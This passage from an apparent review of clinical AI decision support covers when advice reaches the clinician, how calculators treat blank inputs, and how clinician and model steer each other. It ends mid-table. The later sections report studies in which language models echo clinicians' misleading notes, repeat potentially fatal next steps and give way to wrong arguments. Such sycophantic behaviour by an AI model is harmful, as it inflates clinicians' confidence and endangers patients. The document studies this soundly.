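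Kourtidis and colleagues measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so they cannot show that it caused these differences. Some confident GPs may have recognised a familiar pattern and had less need to search. Average certainty was only about 6 out of 10, which left little overconfidence for the list to correct. The researchers also acknowledge that asking people to state how sure they are may itself make them reluctant to change their minds. If so, a clinician-first workflow could entrench a first diagnosis just by making the clinician record it.

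GPs were also quicker to give up a serious diagnosis than a harmless one. In a case of constipation, some GPs read a description suggesting irritable bowel syndrome and others one suggesting bowel cancer, but the further findings were identical. Without a list, GPs who had diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome rated those findings as strong support for it (7.3 out of 10), while those who had diagnosed cancer rated the support for cancer at only 3.2. Some of this gap is reasonable, because one finding, no blood in the stool, makes cancer less likely. But the gap also means that a GP who starts from a harmless explanation will easily find reasons to keep it. A late warning from a model would have to overcome those reasons, whereas an early one might have prevented the GP from settling on that explanation.

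### Language models as first or second opinion

A large language model gives ranked diagnoses with reasons rather than an unordered list. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a system built on GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. One group saw the system's analysis of a written case before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first. The system could then set the two analyses side by side, mark where they disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

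Physicians averaged 75% before using the system, 82% when they saw its output after making their own assessment, and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about ten points. The group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16) on the parts of the score covering the final diagnosis and next steps, which would matter most to a patient.

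Late advice still helped, however. When the AI came second, physicians' scores on those parts rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The comparison also put the late order at some disadvantage, because these physicians pasted their own answers into the system, which then tended to repeat them. The researchers planted no errors, and the system alone scored nearly 90%, so anchoring on its answers would usually have helped. The result might be different with a weaker model.

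The trial used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial in which ordinary GPT-4 barely helped physicians. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the structured comparison of the two analyses. If they are right, requiring clinicians to compare the model's reasoning with their own matters more than who goes first. But the physicians in the newer trial also had more experience with generative AI. 8% had never used it before, compared with 32% in the older trial.

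Other studies confirm that physicians will change their minds when advice comes after their initial answer, although none included a group that saw the AI first. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by a white man for half of them and a Black woman for the rest. The physicians answered four questions and could revise each answer after consulting a 2023 version of GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. There was a lot to correct, since only 12% of physicians had initially answered correctly when asked where to send the patient.

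How much physicians revise seems to depend on how well they know the subject. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians planned each patient's care before seeing an AI's recommendations. Their adherence to guidelines rose from 50.5% before seeing the recommendations to 70.0% after. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but in only 7.5% of specialist ones, where they had more to learn from the AI. Individual habits also matter. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, 17 evaluators set doses for cancer treatment before seeing an AI's advice. They adjusted about half of the doses overall, but two of them never changed any.

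One study found that clinicians agreed more closely with the AI when it came second. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer, while three others and three residents had the AI's answer from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% in the first group and 45% to 62% in the second. But only the doctor or only the AI was right in 6% to 15% of cases when the AI came second, compared with 12% to 37% when it was available throughout.

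Eleven doctors are too few to settle anything, and the two groups were different people with different amounts of experience. A plausible explanation is that most of the late users had good reason to doubt their first answers, since the AI was right in 57% of these cases and junior specialists working alone in only 35%. When the two diagnoses differed, the easiest way to resolve the disagreement was to adopt the AI's. Clinicians who have no confidence in their first diagnosis get little protection from it when the model is wrong.

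### Reading order in imaging

In most imaging studies, the clinician has all the information from the start and cannot ask the patient anything. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI gave a confidence score for every finding and displayed a red flag if the score reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output with the image. The other eight recorded their answers before they saw the AI's output.

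Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once agreed with it more, reporting 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% in the clinician-first group. Among the findings that radiologists rarely dispute, those who saw the output at once were right more often when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and less often when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). At those rates, the clinician-first order would give better results only if the AI were wrong more than about a third of the time, but it was wrong on about 6% of all findings. These differences are small and uncertain, however, and overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups (91% and 90%).

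The radiologists who had recorded their answers first hardly used the AI. They revised only 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with it, although it was more accurate than they were. They found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. Recording their answers first protected their judgement from the AI's influence, but they also lost most of the benefit of having it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a task they have just completed. That reluctance would be especially strong here, since each X-ray required 33 answers.

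An alert about a single dangerous condition is harder to ignore. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency physicians read chest X-rays and then saw an AI's output about pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. After the alert, they ordered a CT scan in about two thirds of the subtle cases they had first missed. To order a scan, a physician only has to think the AI might be right. The study used only correct AI output, though, so it cannot show how many needless scans false alerts would cause.

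Breast screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram, so an AI can take the first reader's place. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with mammograms from 220 women, including 95 cancers. Four radiologists read second and could see the first reader's marks, which came from either an AI or another radiologist. Final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Sensitivity was 85.2% and 90.7%, respectively.

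The lower accuracy came mainly from the AI's extra false alarms, not from excessive deference to it. Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. They may have been more suspicious of the AI, but its mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. They corrected 63% of its false alarms about coarse, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about benign masses.

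Missed cancers, which left no mark on the screen, were harder to correct than false alarms. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. Because every second reader saw another reader's marks, we cannot tell from the study how many of the 52 they would have found on an unmarked image. In the English eye-tracking experiment, readers missed cancers that the software had left unmarked, which suggests that the second readers would have found more. The study by Sossavi and colleagues has an author who works for the AI's maker.

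There is less evidence on reading order for lung cancer. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (2024), a review of CT screening studies, found that in nearly all of the studies, radiologists saw the AI's output while reading the scan. With the output, they found more cancers and nodules but usually raised more false alarms. These studies cannot establish whether radiologists would keep the benefit with fewer false alarms if they read the scan alone first.

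### Why the order matters in some experiments and not in others

Five of these studies used the same kind of advice in both orders.

| Study | What the clinician saw | Could early advice change what information they gathered? | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostopoulou and colleagues (2014) | Unranked list | Yes | 69% early, 65% late |
| Sibbald and colleagues | List of diagnoses | No | 25% early, 30% late |
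| Everett and colleagues | Ranked diagnoses with reasons | No | 85% early, 82% late |
| Huang and colleagues | Ranked diagnoses | No | Similar |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Confidence score and flag for each finding | No | 91% early, 90% late |

An unranked list is useful mainly for the questions it prompts. The GPs in the English trial could ask about an early suggestion. The Canadian participants could not ask questions, and early suggestions lost most of their value once participants had read the case. To act on a late list, clinicians have to replace their own diagnosis with one of many, with no reason to prefer it, so it is not surprising that few GPs benefited. A language model's late answer is easier to act on because it names a likely diagnosis and gives reasons for it.

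The same feature makes a single answer riskier to show early, because one confident answer can anchor a clinician more strongly than a list of 17 diagnoses. Labels add to the effect, as the dog X-rays show. Radiologists in the model-first group reported 20% of the findings when the AI's confidence was just under the 60% threshold for a flag, and 48% when it was just over. The figures for the clinician-first group were 25% and 40%. These radiologists gave most of their answers before seeing any flags, so their 15-point increase must mostly reflect differences between the findings themselves. The other 13 points or so of the model-first group's 28-point increase are probably the effect of the flag. A difference of a few points in the AI's confidence should not change reporting that much, and presumably would have changed it less without the red triangle.

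A cancer risk calculator gives a probability for one disease, and none of these experiments varied when GPs saw such a score. An early list of diseases reminds the GP what to ask about, but a risk of 1% after the first symptom may lead the GP to think there is no need to ask. In the example of the man with abdominal pain, the GP went on to ask about his bowels, but a busier or more confident GP might not have. Each score in that consultation also came after the findings the GP had entered and before the next question, so it was both late and early.

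The evidence fits best with giving clinicians possibilities early, while they can still investigate them, and giving them a probability or verdict after they have formed their own view. This would still depend on clinicians being willing to reconsider. The veterinary radiologists mostly were not, and the most confident GPs were the least likely to change their minds.

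## What a probability means when inputs are missing

A probability shown early in a consultation is based on fewer facts than one shown later. A risk calculator has a field for each symptom and test result, and most are blank at the start. How the program handles the blanks determines which group of patients the probability describes. Two calculators can show different risks for the same man and both be right, if one figure is for men like him with a normal blood test and the other is for men like him regardless of their blood test results.

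### What a program can do with a blank field

Suppose that a patient's age and symptoms give a 2% risk of bowel cancer, and that the GP refers anyone above 3%. (The 3% is NICE's threshold, and the other figures are invented.) A blood test is available. A positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 5, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.7. At 2% the odds are 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. A positive result raises them to 0.102, which is a risk of 9.3%, and a negative result lowers them to 0.0143, a risk of 1.4%. If 10,000 such patients all had the test, these would be the results:

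| | Cancer | No cancer | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 70 | 684 | 754 | 9.3% |
| Negative test | 130 | 9,116 | 9,246 | 1.4% |
| All patients | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 | 2.0% |

Suppose the GP opens the calculator before ordering the test and leaves the test result field blank. The simplest program treats the blank as a normal result and displays 1.4%. That figure is right for the 9,246 patients whose test would be negative and much too low for the other 754. Skyline's bowel cancer calculator treats blank symptom fields this way.

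Another program might fill in the average result. If it codes a negative test as 0 and a positive one as 1, it enters 0.075, because 7.5% of these patients test positive. If it adds up evidence in log-odds, it would then display a risk of 1.6%. The patients' average risk is 2%, and the two figures differ because averaging the inputs to a formula is different from averaging the risks it produces. No patient has a test result of 0.075, so the 1.6% does not describe any real group of patients.

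A program can also impute the result, which means predicting it from the fields that the GP has filled in. If it enters only the most likely result, which for this patient is "negative", the screen again shows 1.4%. If it instead calculates the risk under each possible result and weights the two by their probabilities, it gets 0.075 × 9.3% + 0.925 × 1.4% = 2.0%. This is the correct figure for an untested patient, but it adds no information about the patient, because the prediction comes from the same age and symptoms that gave the original 2%.

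The developer could instead supply a smaller model that never uses the blood test and gives 2% directly. This is hard to do in practice because a calculator with ten optional fields has 1,024 possible combinations of filled and blank fields, and each would need its own model.

Finally, the program can withhold the probability until the field is filled in. The GP then sees nothing misleading, but also gets no help when deciding which tests to order, and may order the missing test just to get a probability.

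### How a blank can discourage the test

A GP who sees 1.4%, less than half the referral threshold, may reasonably decide to stop there. But the 1.4% is calculated as if the test the GP would be skipping had already come back normal. If GPs stopped there with all 10,000 patients, they would miss the 754 who would test positive, 70 of whom have cancer.

The correct figure, 2%, is also below the threshold, so the GP should not refer the patient yet in either case. But the blank makes the patient seem further from referral. A GP who orders blood tests for anyone above 1.5%, for example, would order one at 2% but not at 1.4%. Such a rule is a poor guide anyway, because a test can be worth ordering when one of its results would change the decision. Here, a positive result would take anyone with an untested risk above about 0.6% past the threshold.

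Treating a blank as normal can change whether a patient is referred. A patient whose estimated risk without the test result is between 3% and 4.2% should be referred now, but the program would display a risk below 3%. The error also grows with the number of blanks. If three such tests were missing, each providing independent evidence, the patient with a 2% risk would appear to have a risk of 0.7%.

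A GP can make matters worse by counting the test twice. Suppose the GP reads 1.4%, orders the test, gets a negative result and lowers the estimate to 1%. The program had already assumed a negative result, so the risk is still 1.4%. This is an unusual form of signal dependence neglect, because the program used the result before the test was done.

If a program reads blanks as normal, the score does not change when the GP enters a negative result. If every abnormal finding also adds risk, the score can only stay the same or rise as findings come in. An accurate risk would fall slightly for most patients and rise sharply for a few. A GP who notices that the scores never fall therefore has good reason not to be reassured by a low initial score.

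The GPs in the QCancer vignette experiment tended to resist low scores, but they were deciding whether to refer and already had the relevant findings. A busy GP deciding whether to order a blood count has less reason to question a low score.

### Why a blank carries information

Doctors order tests for patients who worry them, so tested patients differ from untested ones before any result comes back. *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty* (Burns, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) points out that a doctor's decision to test often predicts some diseases, including cancer, better than the test result does.

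To see how this can happen in the invented example, suppose GPs test 2,000 of the 10,000 patients because of something the calculator has no field for, such as how ill the patient looks. Of the patients tested, 120 (6%) have cancer, as do 80 (1%) of the 8,000 not tested. The overall risk is still 2%. If the test works equally well in both groups, the risks are as follows.

| | Before any test | After a negative test | After a positive test |
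|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who worry the GP | 6% | 4.3% | 24% |
| Other patients | 1% | 0.7% | 4.8% |

A patient who was tested because the GP was worried still has a 4.3% risk after a normal result, more than four times the risk of a patient nobody thought to test. Treating a missing result as normal puts these two patients in the same group.

A model that learns from past records may pick up this pattern and treat a blank as a sign of low risk. It would then give 1% to anyone without a test. That is accurate for patients whom a GP has examined and decided not to test. However, a GP who consults the model to decide whether to test has not made that decision yet, and if the patient worries them, the real risk is 6%. The model's 1% reflects the judgement of earlier GPs about other patients. If GPs began to order tests based on the model's figure, a blank would no longer reflect a doctor's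 lack of concern, and the 1% would stop being accurate too.

Recording habits also affect what a missing input means. GPs recorded far more symptoms and signs with the prototype that Kostopoulou and colleagues tested than with their usual system. A blank in a full record often means that the GP asked and the patient said no, but in a sparse record it may only mean that the GP was busy. A tool that improves note-keeping may therefore make its own predictions less accurate if its model learned what blanks mean from sparse records.

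A similar problem arises when a patient has a test result that no doctor had reason to want. In a vignette by Burns and colleagues, Mrs B is anaemic from heavy periods and short of breath. Someone other than her GP has ordered a D-dimer, a blood test that can point to a clot in the lungs, which her GP did not think she needed. The result is positive. In the table above, a positive result means a 24% risk for a patient who worried the GP and only 4.8% for anyone else. A model trained on tests ordered on suspicion would overestimate the risk for patients like Mrs B, and for everyone in a practice that started testing routinely.

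### Calibration early in a work-up

A model is calibrated if, among patients it assigns a 2% risk, about 2 in 100 have the disease. A model can be calibrated at the end of a work-up, when all the results are available, but not at the beginning, when some are missing.

Once all 10,000 patients have had the blood test, the program that reads blanks as normal displays 9.3% for those with a positive result and 1.4% for the rest, and both figures are exactly right. Before the test, it displays 1.4% for everyone, which amounts to predicting 141 cancers when there are 200. A developer who validated the program only on complete records would miss this error because none of those records has a blank.

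Complete records also come from unusual patients. In the second version of the example, only the 2,000 patients who worried their GP have a test result. A model trained only on them would associate a normal result with a risk of 4.3%. If it then treated blanks as normal, it would assign that same risk to the 8,000 untested patients, whose risk is 1%. So the same treatment of blanks can make the displayed risk too low or several times too high, depending on whose records the developer used. The GP could not tell from the screen which had happened. To find out, the developer would have to check the model's predictions against the records as they stood at each stage.

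More complete data does not always make a model more accurate. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* compared the leading diagnoses of four language models after the first 24 hours of data with their diagnoses from the complete record. All four were less accurate with the complete record. GPT-5.1, for example, fell from 64.7% to 59.2%, and DeepSeek V3.1 from 68.5% to 57.1%. Chance could explain each of these drops, but the expected improvement did not appear. But intensive care patients have usually had many tests by the end of their first day, so this comparison is a poor guide to the first five minutes with a GP.

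Some evaluations make early predictions look better than they are by including information that wasn't yet available. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 92 studies that used an American hospital database to predict what would happen during a patient's stay. In 37 of them, the inputs included diagnosis codes that the hospital finalised only after the patient had gone home.

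### Complete records compared with stepwise ones

Chen and colleagues' own audit, released in November 2026, measured how much difference the later information makes. They used the records of 96 cardiology inpatients at a Chinese teaching hospital and divided each stay into checkpoints, one at admission and one for each later day with new results. At each checkpoint, an AI system had to give a working diagnosis and recommend tests, treatment and whether to keep the patient in hospital.

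Five models decided what to do at each checkpoint under two conditions. In the stepwise condition, they saw only the results available by that checkpoint. In the complete-record condition, they saw the objective findings from the whole stay at every checkpoint. Another language model then judged whether each decision was defensible given what a doctor could have known at the time.

| | Complete record | Stepwise |
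|---|---|---|
| Acceptable final diagnosis | 77.8% | 77.4% |
| Working diagnosis already matched the final one | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| Intermediate decisions defensible at the time | 41.9% | 69.7% |
| Stays with at least one unacceptable intermediate decision | 88.7% | 55.3% |

With the complete record, the models got the working diagnosis right slightly more often, but far fewer of their decisions made sense at the time. They were using results that did not exist yet, so a clinician at the bedside could not have justified the same decisions. An evaluator who checked only the diagnosis would see only the improvement.

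The researchers had given each result a random identifier, so they could count how often a model cited a result from after the decision it was making. Models did this in 52.8% of intermediate decisions, a figure that does not depend on the judging model. The complete record also changed what the models ordered. At admission, Google's Gemma-3-27B requested 0.67 fewer immediate tests per patient than in the stepwise condition and recommended 0.53 more treatments. A model that has already seen a result has little reason to order the test, so judging its early advice from complete records shows very little about whether it prompts doctors to order the tests they need.

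The direction of the difference is more certain than the exact percentages. Only the judging model scored the comparison between the two conditions. When Chen and colleagues had physicians check its ratings of stepwise decisions, the model and the physicians agreed only weakly on which decisions were unacceptable (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model also rated potential harm more severely than the physicians did. This should affect both conditions, so it is unlikely to explain the 28-point gap between them.

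The models also started with more information than a screening model would. In 79 of the 96 cases, the admission note already included the referring outpatient doctor's diagnosis, which must partly explain why the working diagnosis matched the final one 87.4% of the time in the stepwise condition. Performance also varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made an unacceptable decision in only 7.3% of stays with stepwise records, compared with 65.6% with the complete record.

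Stepwise evaluation also reveals problems that a final score would hide. The physicians rated a sample of the stepwise runs for the harm that could foreseeably result if a doctor followed the advice. Among runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common fault was failing to recommend something urgent. The share of potentially harmful decisions rose from 23% at admission to 29% at the last checkpoint before discharge, so sparse early data was not the main problem. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, likewise argue that benchmarks should assess a system's reasoning, the safety of its process and its final output.

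### A system that asks for what is missing

Microsoft has tested a different approach, in which the AI requests missing information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The doctor or AI system first sees two or three sentences about the patient, then must ask questions, order tests and decide when to commit to a diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only on request. The benchmark scores the final diagnosis and adds up the cost of the tests.

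Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks for mistakes. The system treats the result of a test that hasn't been done as unknown rather than normal.

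Nori and colleagues describe a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered in the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in hospital. Its question about hand sanitiser supplied the missing input, and it reached the right diagnosis for $795.

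In 2025, 21 experienced generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 20% of the cases they attempted, at an average cost of $2,963. MAI-DxO running on o3 got 80% right for about $2,400. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they could not use search engines or reference sources. In the later version of the study, which *Science* published in October 2026, physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, while MAI-DxO scored 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a new set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

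These large differences show that an AI system can do well when it starts with very little information and has to choose what to find out. The benchmark does not score the probabilities the system gives along the way, so the results don't show that those are accurate. In the 2025 version, every patient had a disease, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, which are the main harm of screening, where nearly everyone is healthy. The physicians and the AI also worked separately, so the study contains no evidence about how a physician would treat the system's early suggestions.

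Players in the benchmark often asked for tests that the published case did not mention, and at first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available". Players could infer from this reply that the doctors in the real case had not ordered the test, and so that it probably would not lead to the diagnosis. The researchers then had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case. *SDBench*, the benchmark's current web page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, still describes this method.

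Inventing a missing result resembles imputation, but the gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, so its invented results can contain real evidence about the disease. A calculator in a clinic can only estimate a missing value from what the GP has entered. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, real and invented, concluded that none gave the diagnosis away. In Chen and colleagues' audit, by contrast, a test that the hospital never performed returns no result. This is more faithful to the record, but a model that orders a sensible test the hospital didn't do gets no information from it.

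### Whether clinicians allow for missing data

A direct test would be to show GPs the same patient with the same 2% risk, tell half of them that the figure accounts for a blood count and the other half that the count is missing, and record how far they adjust their own estimates and whether they order the count. Agarwal and colleagues and Kostopoulou and colleagues measured how much weight radiologists and GPs give to a probability, but their experiments did not vary whether participants were told that an input was missing. What follows is therefore inferred from related results.

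Most of the evidence suggests that clinicians would make too little allowance for missing data. The radiologists neglected the overlap between their AI's evidence and their own, and clinicians who miss this overlap may also miss gaps in the model's data. Explaining the cancer algorithm to GPs made no discernible difference to how far they moved towards its output. An explanation of how it handles missing inputs might be just as easy to read and forget, although a warning beside the on-screen score could work differently.

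The Canadian study of the Isabel program is more relevant here, because the early group used it before reading the details of the case. They still added more diagnoses from its list than the late group did, so they do not seem to have discounted the list for being based on so little information. But they also had fewer ideas of their own at that stage, and adding a diagnosis to a list does not commit a clinician to anything, whereas accepting a low probability may mean sending a patient home.

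Burns and colleagues studied how GPs respond to risk information that they have reason to doubt. In interviews, nine GPs in Cornwall thought aloud about three low-risk patients. After each GP had settled on a plan, the researchers introduced a worrying result that the GP would not normally have sought: a sepsis score, a D-dimer result or a lung cancer risk score. The new information tended to dominate the consultation. One GP admitted that it had not altered the likely diagnosis but said that "it still changes how you feel about the consultation". Several feared being sued if they ignored it, but another GP said, "I just dismiss it".

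With so few participants, four of whom already knew the interviewer, the study can show that these reactions occur but not how common they are. All three results were also alarming, and fear of missing something serious gave the GPs a reason to act on them. A falsely low score creates no such fear, so it may be easier to ignore, but it also gives a busy GP a reason to move on.

A GP who distrusts a score with missing inputs may still correct it badly. Giving less weight to the 1.4% means staying closer to their own first estimate, which helps only if that estimate was more accurate. The untested patient's risk is 2%. To work that out from the 1.4% on screen, the GP has to know that the program treated the blank as a normal result and how much a normal result lowers the odds.

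## How repeated consultation lets clinician and model influence each other

Fields rarely stay blank at random, because the GP decides what to ask and enter, usually with a diagnosis in mind. Suppose the GP who sees the man with abdominal pain suspects irritable bowel syndrome. The GP asks about stress and bloating but not about bleeding or weight loss, and enters only what the man has mentioned. The calculator treats the other symptoms as absent and displays a low risk of cancer. The GP takes this as support for irritable bowel syndrome and has even less reason to ask about bleeding. No single step looks careless, but the GP's hypothesis has helped to produce the figure that seems to confirm it, and this can happen again at each further consultation.

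In *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?*, Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021) found signs of this selection in the notes from the trial in which GPs saw actors with their usual record system and with a prototype that lists diagnoses. Five other GPs judged which findings were relevant to each diagnosis. With the usual system, 71% of the items in a GP's notes related to that GP's final diagnosis. With the prototype, 63% did, and the number of other items rose from about four per consultation to six. A tool that displays alternatives can therefore weaken the loop.

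The GP probably selected some of what went into the notes after deciding on the diagnosis, since notes written after the patient left may record what justifies it. But a calculator that fills its fields from the patient's record would still start from that selection at the next visit.

### Steering a calculator through its entries

Clinicians can influence a fixed risk calculator only through the data they enter, because the same entries always produce the same risk, whatever the GP thinks is wrong with the patient. But GPs can enter very different data after hearing the same patient's story. In *Implementing a QCancer risk tool into general practice consultations*, Chiang, Glance and colleagues (2015) trained actors to present two cases consistently to 15 Australian GPs, who had a version of QCancer covering ten cancers.

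For the first case, the calculated risk of ovarian cancer ranged from 3.2% to 33.3%. For the second, lung cancer ranged from 9.4% to 40.5%, while pancreatic cancer, the most likely diagnosis, ranged only from 8.7% to 12.0%. Some GPs entered bloating as abdominal swelling and others as abdominal pain. For constipation, some ticked "constipation", some "change in bowel habits" and some both. The GPs may simply have understood the patient differently, and the study does not show that they chose entries to suit a diagnosis. But the tenfold range for ovarian cancer shows how much a GP's hypothesis could change the result if it influenced which boxes they ticked.

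The calculator could also interrupt the loop, because it works out the risk of all ten cancers from whatever the GP enters. One GP admitted, "I had already fixated on the bowel stuff", and said the output was a useful prompt to consider ovarian cancer.

### Steering a language model with an opinion

Clinicians can also tell a language model what they think, and Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how much this changes its answers in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They use the term content steering for when a model takes up the clinician's diagnoses or plans and returns them as if they came from independent analysis. This differs from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, because a clinician can see open agreement, whereas a steered answer looks like a second opinion.

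Lopez and colleagues tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the configurations differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration analysed each case 20 times under three conditions: alone, with an expert's notes, and with misleading notes. The expert's notes listed possible diagnoses, including the correct one, and sensible next steps. For the misleading notes, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. The researchers instructed the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

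The models' answers still incorporated the clinician's material. The share of answers that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% without the notes to 93.5% with them. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Only the increase counts as steering, since a model and an expert will often produce the same items independently.

With the expert's notes, the correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. With the misleading notes, it appeared 5.4 points less often, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, whereas Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with reasoning turned off and 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher settings, but more reasoning did not consistently help Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

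These averages do not show that sharing an opinion does four times as much good as harm. The expert had already written down the correct diagnosis, so a model could produce the whole gain by copying it, and the expert would learn little from seeing it again. The notes also made models more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first, which could help an expert with a long list. The loss affects the clinician who has not thought of the correct diagnosis and most needs someone else to suggest it. The misleading notes were also fairly mild, since they left out the correct diagnosis but did not argue for a wrong one.

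Answers written by real physicians also had a strong effect. Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the answers physicians had written in the trial by Everett and colleagues. This raised the share of runs in which the model's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the physician's from 8.3% to 79.4%. GPT-4o was among the most easily steered models, so this result probably overstates the effect on newer ones.

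The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps by how much harm they could cause. On average, the configurations repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, but only 5% in more than half of the runs. The chance that a clinician who asks once will see such a step repeated is therefore well below 32%. GPT-4o did far worse, repeating 78% at least once and 30% in more than half of the runs. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11% at least once, and across all levels of harm it recommended hardly more of these steps than without the notes. Prompts that flag the clinician's uncertainty prevented much of this repetition, though not reliably for the most dangerous steps.

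### Counting the same evidence again

When a model repeats a clinician's own conclusion, it does harm if the clinician counts the answer as new evidence. Suppose 5% of similar patients have a disease, and the clinician's findings multiply the odds by 4. The clinician tells a language model the findings and what they suggest, and the model returns the same conclusion without adding anything. If the clinician treats that answer as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by another factor of 4, and asking again raises their estimate further.

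| | Odds | Clinician's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before any findings | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| After the clinician's own findings | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| After the first echo | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| After the second echo | 64 to 19 | 77% |

The correct figure is still 17%, because nobody has learnt anything new about the patient since the second row. This is the most extreme case of signal dependence neglect, because the two sources overlap completely.

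The echo can also grow. If the clinician mentions the 46% and the model returns 46% as its own estimate, that output looks like new evidence that multiplies the odds by 16, and the clinician's belief rises to 93%. A fixed calculator cannot do this because it returns the same number for the same entries, and a GP who sees 6% twice will probably realise that the second result adds no information. A language model can phrase its answer differently each time, which may make the repetition harder to spot.

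Giving the model little weight slows the process but doesn't stop it. If a clinician gives the model's evidence a weight of 0.26, as radiologists did with their AI, and gives their own evidence full weight, the first echo would raise the 17% to 23% and the second to 30%. About four such echoes have the same effect as one that the clinician counts in full.

In practice, a model's answer partly repeats what the clinician entered and partly adds analysis, and the two are harder to separate when the clinician gathers information in stages. When the GP's calculator went from 1% to 2.5% to 6%, the last figure already included the abdominal pain behind the first. A GP who treats the three readings as separate pieces of evidence counts the pain three times, so only the latest reading should matter.

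Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, describe the same problem more generally. They imagine a perfectly rational person who tells a chatbot their current hypothesis and receives examples. If the examples are a fair sample of reality, the person gradually approaches the truth. If the chatbot selects examples that fit the hypothesis and the person doesn't know this, each example makes the person more confident. Across many such people, the share who favour each hypothesis stays the same on average, so the group gets no closer to the truth even as its members become more certain. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a chatbot that validates whatever the user has just said.

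Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 lay people, who tried to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. When GPT-5.1 supplied further examples without special instructions, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points. A five-minute number puzzle cannot show how strongly this would affect clinicians. But a GP who asks a model what supports a diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome is making a similar request, and will probably get a list of supporting findings whether or not the patient has it.

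### When clinician and model disagree

Lopez and colleagues also simulated arguments over several turns. The model first chose one diagnosis from its list. If it chose wrongly, a simulated clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, and if it chose correctly, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Ideally, the model would change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second.

The table shows how often some of the models gave way. The last column is calculated from those rates, assuming that the clinician initially thought their own diagnosis and the model's equally likely, and that one of the two was right.

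| Model | Gave way to a correct clinician | Gave way to a wrong clinician | Clinician's justified confidence after the model gives way |
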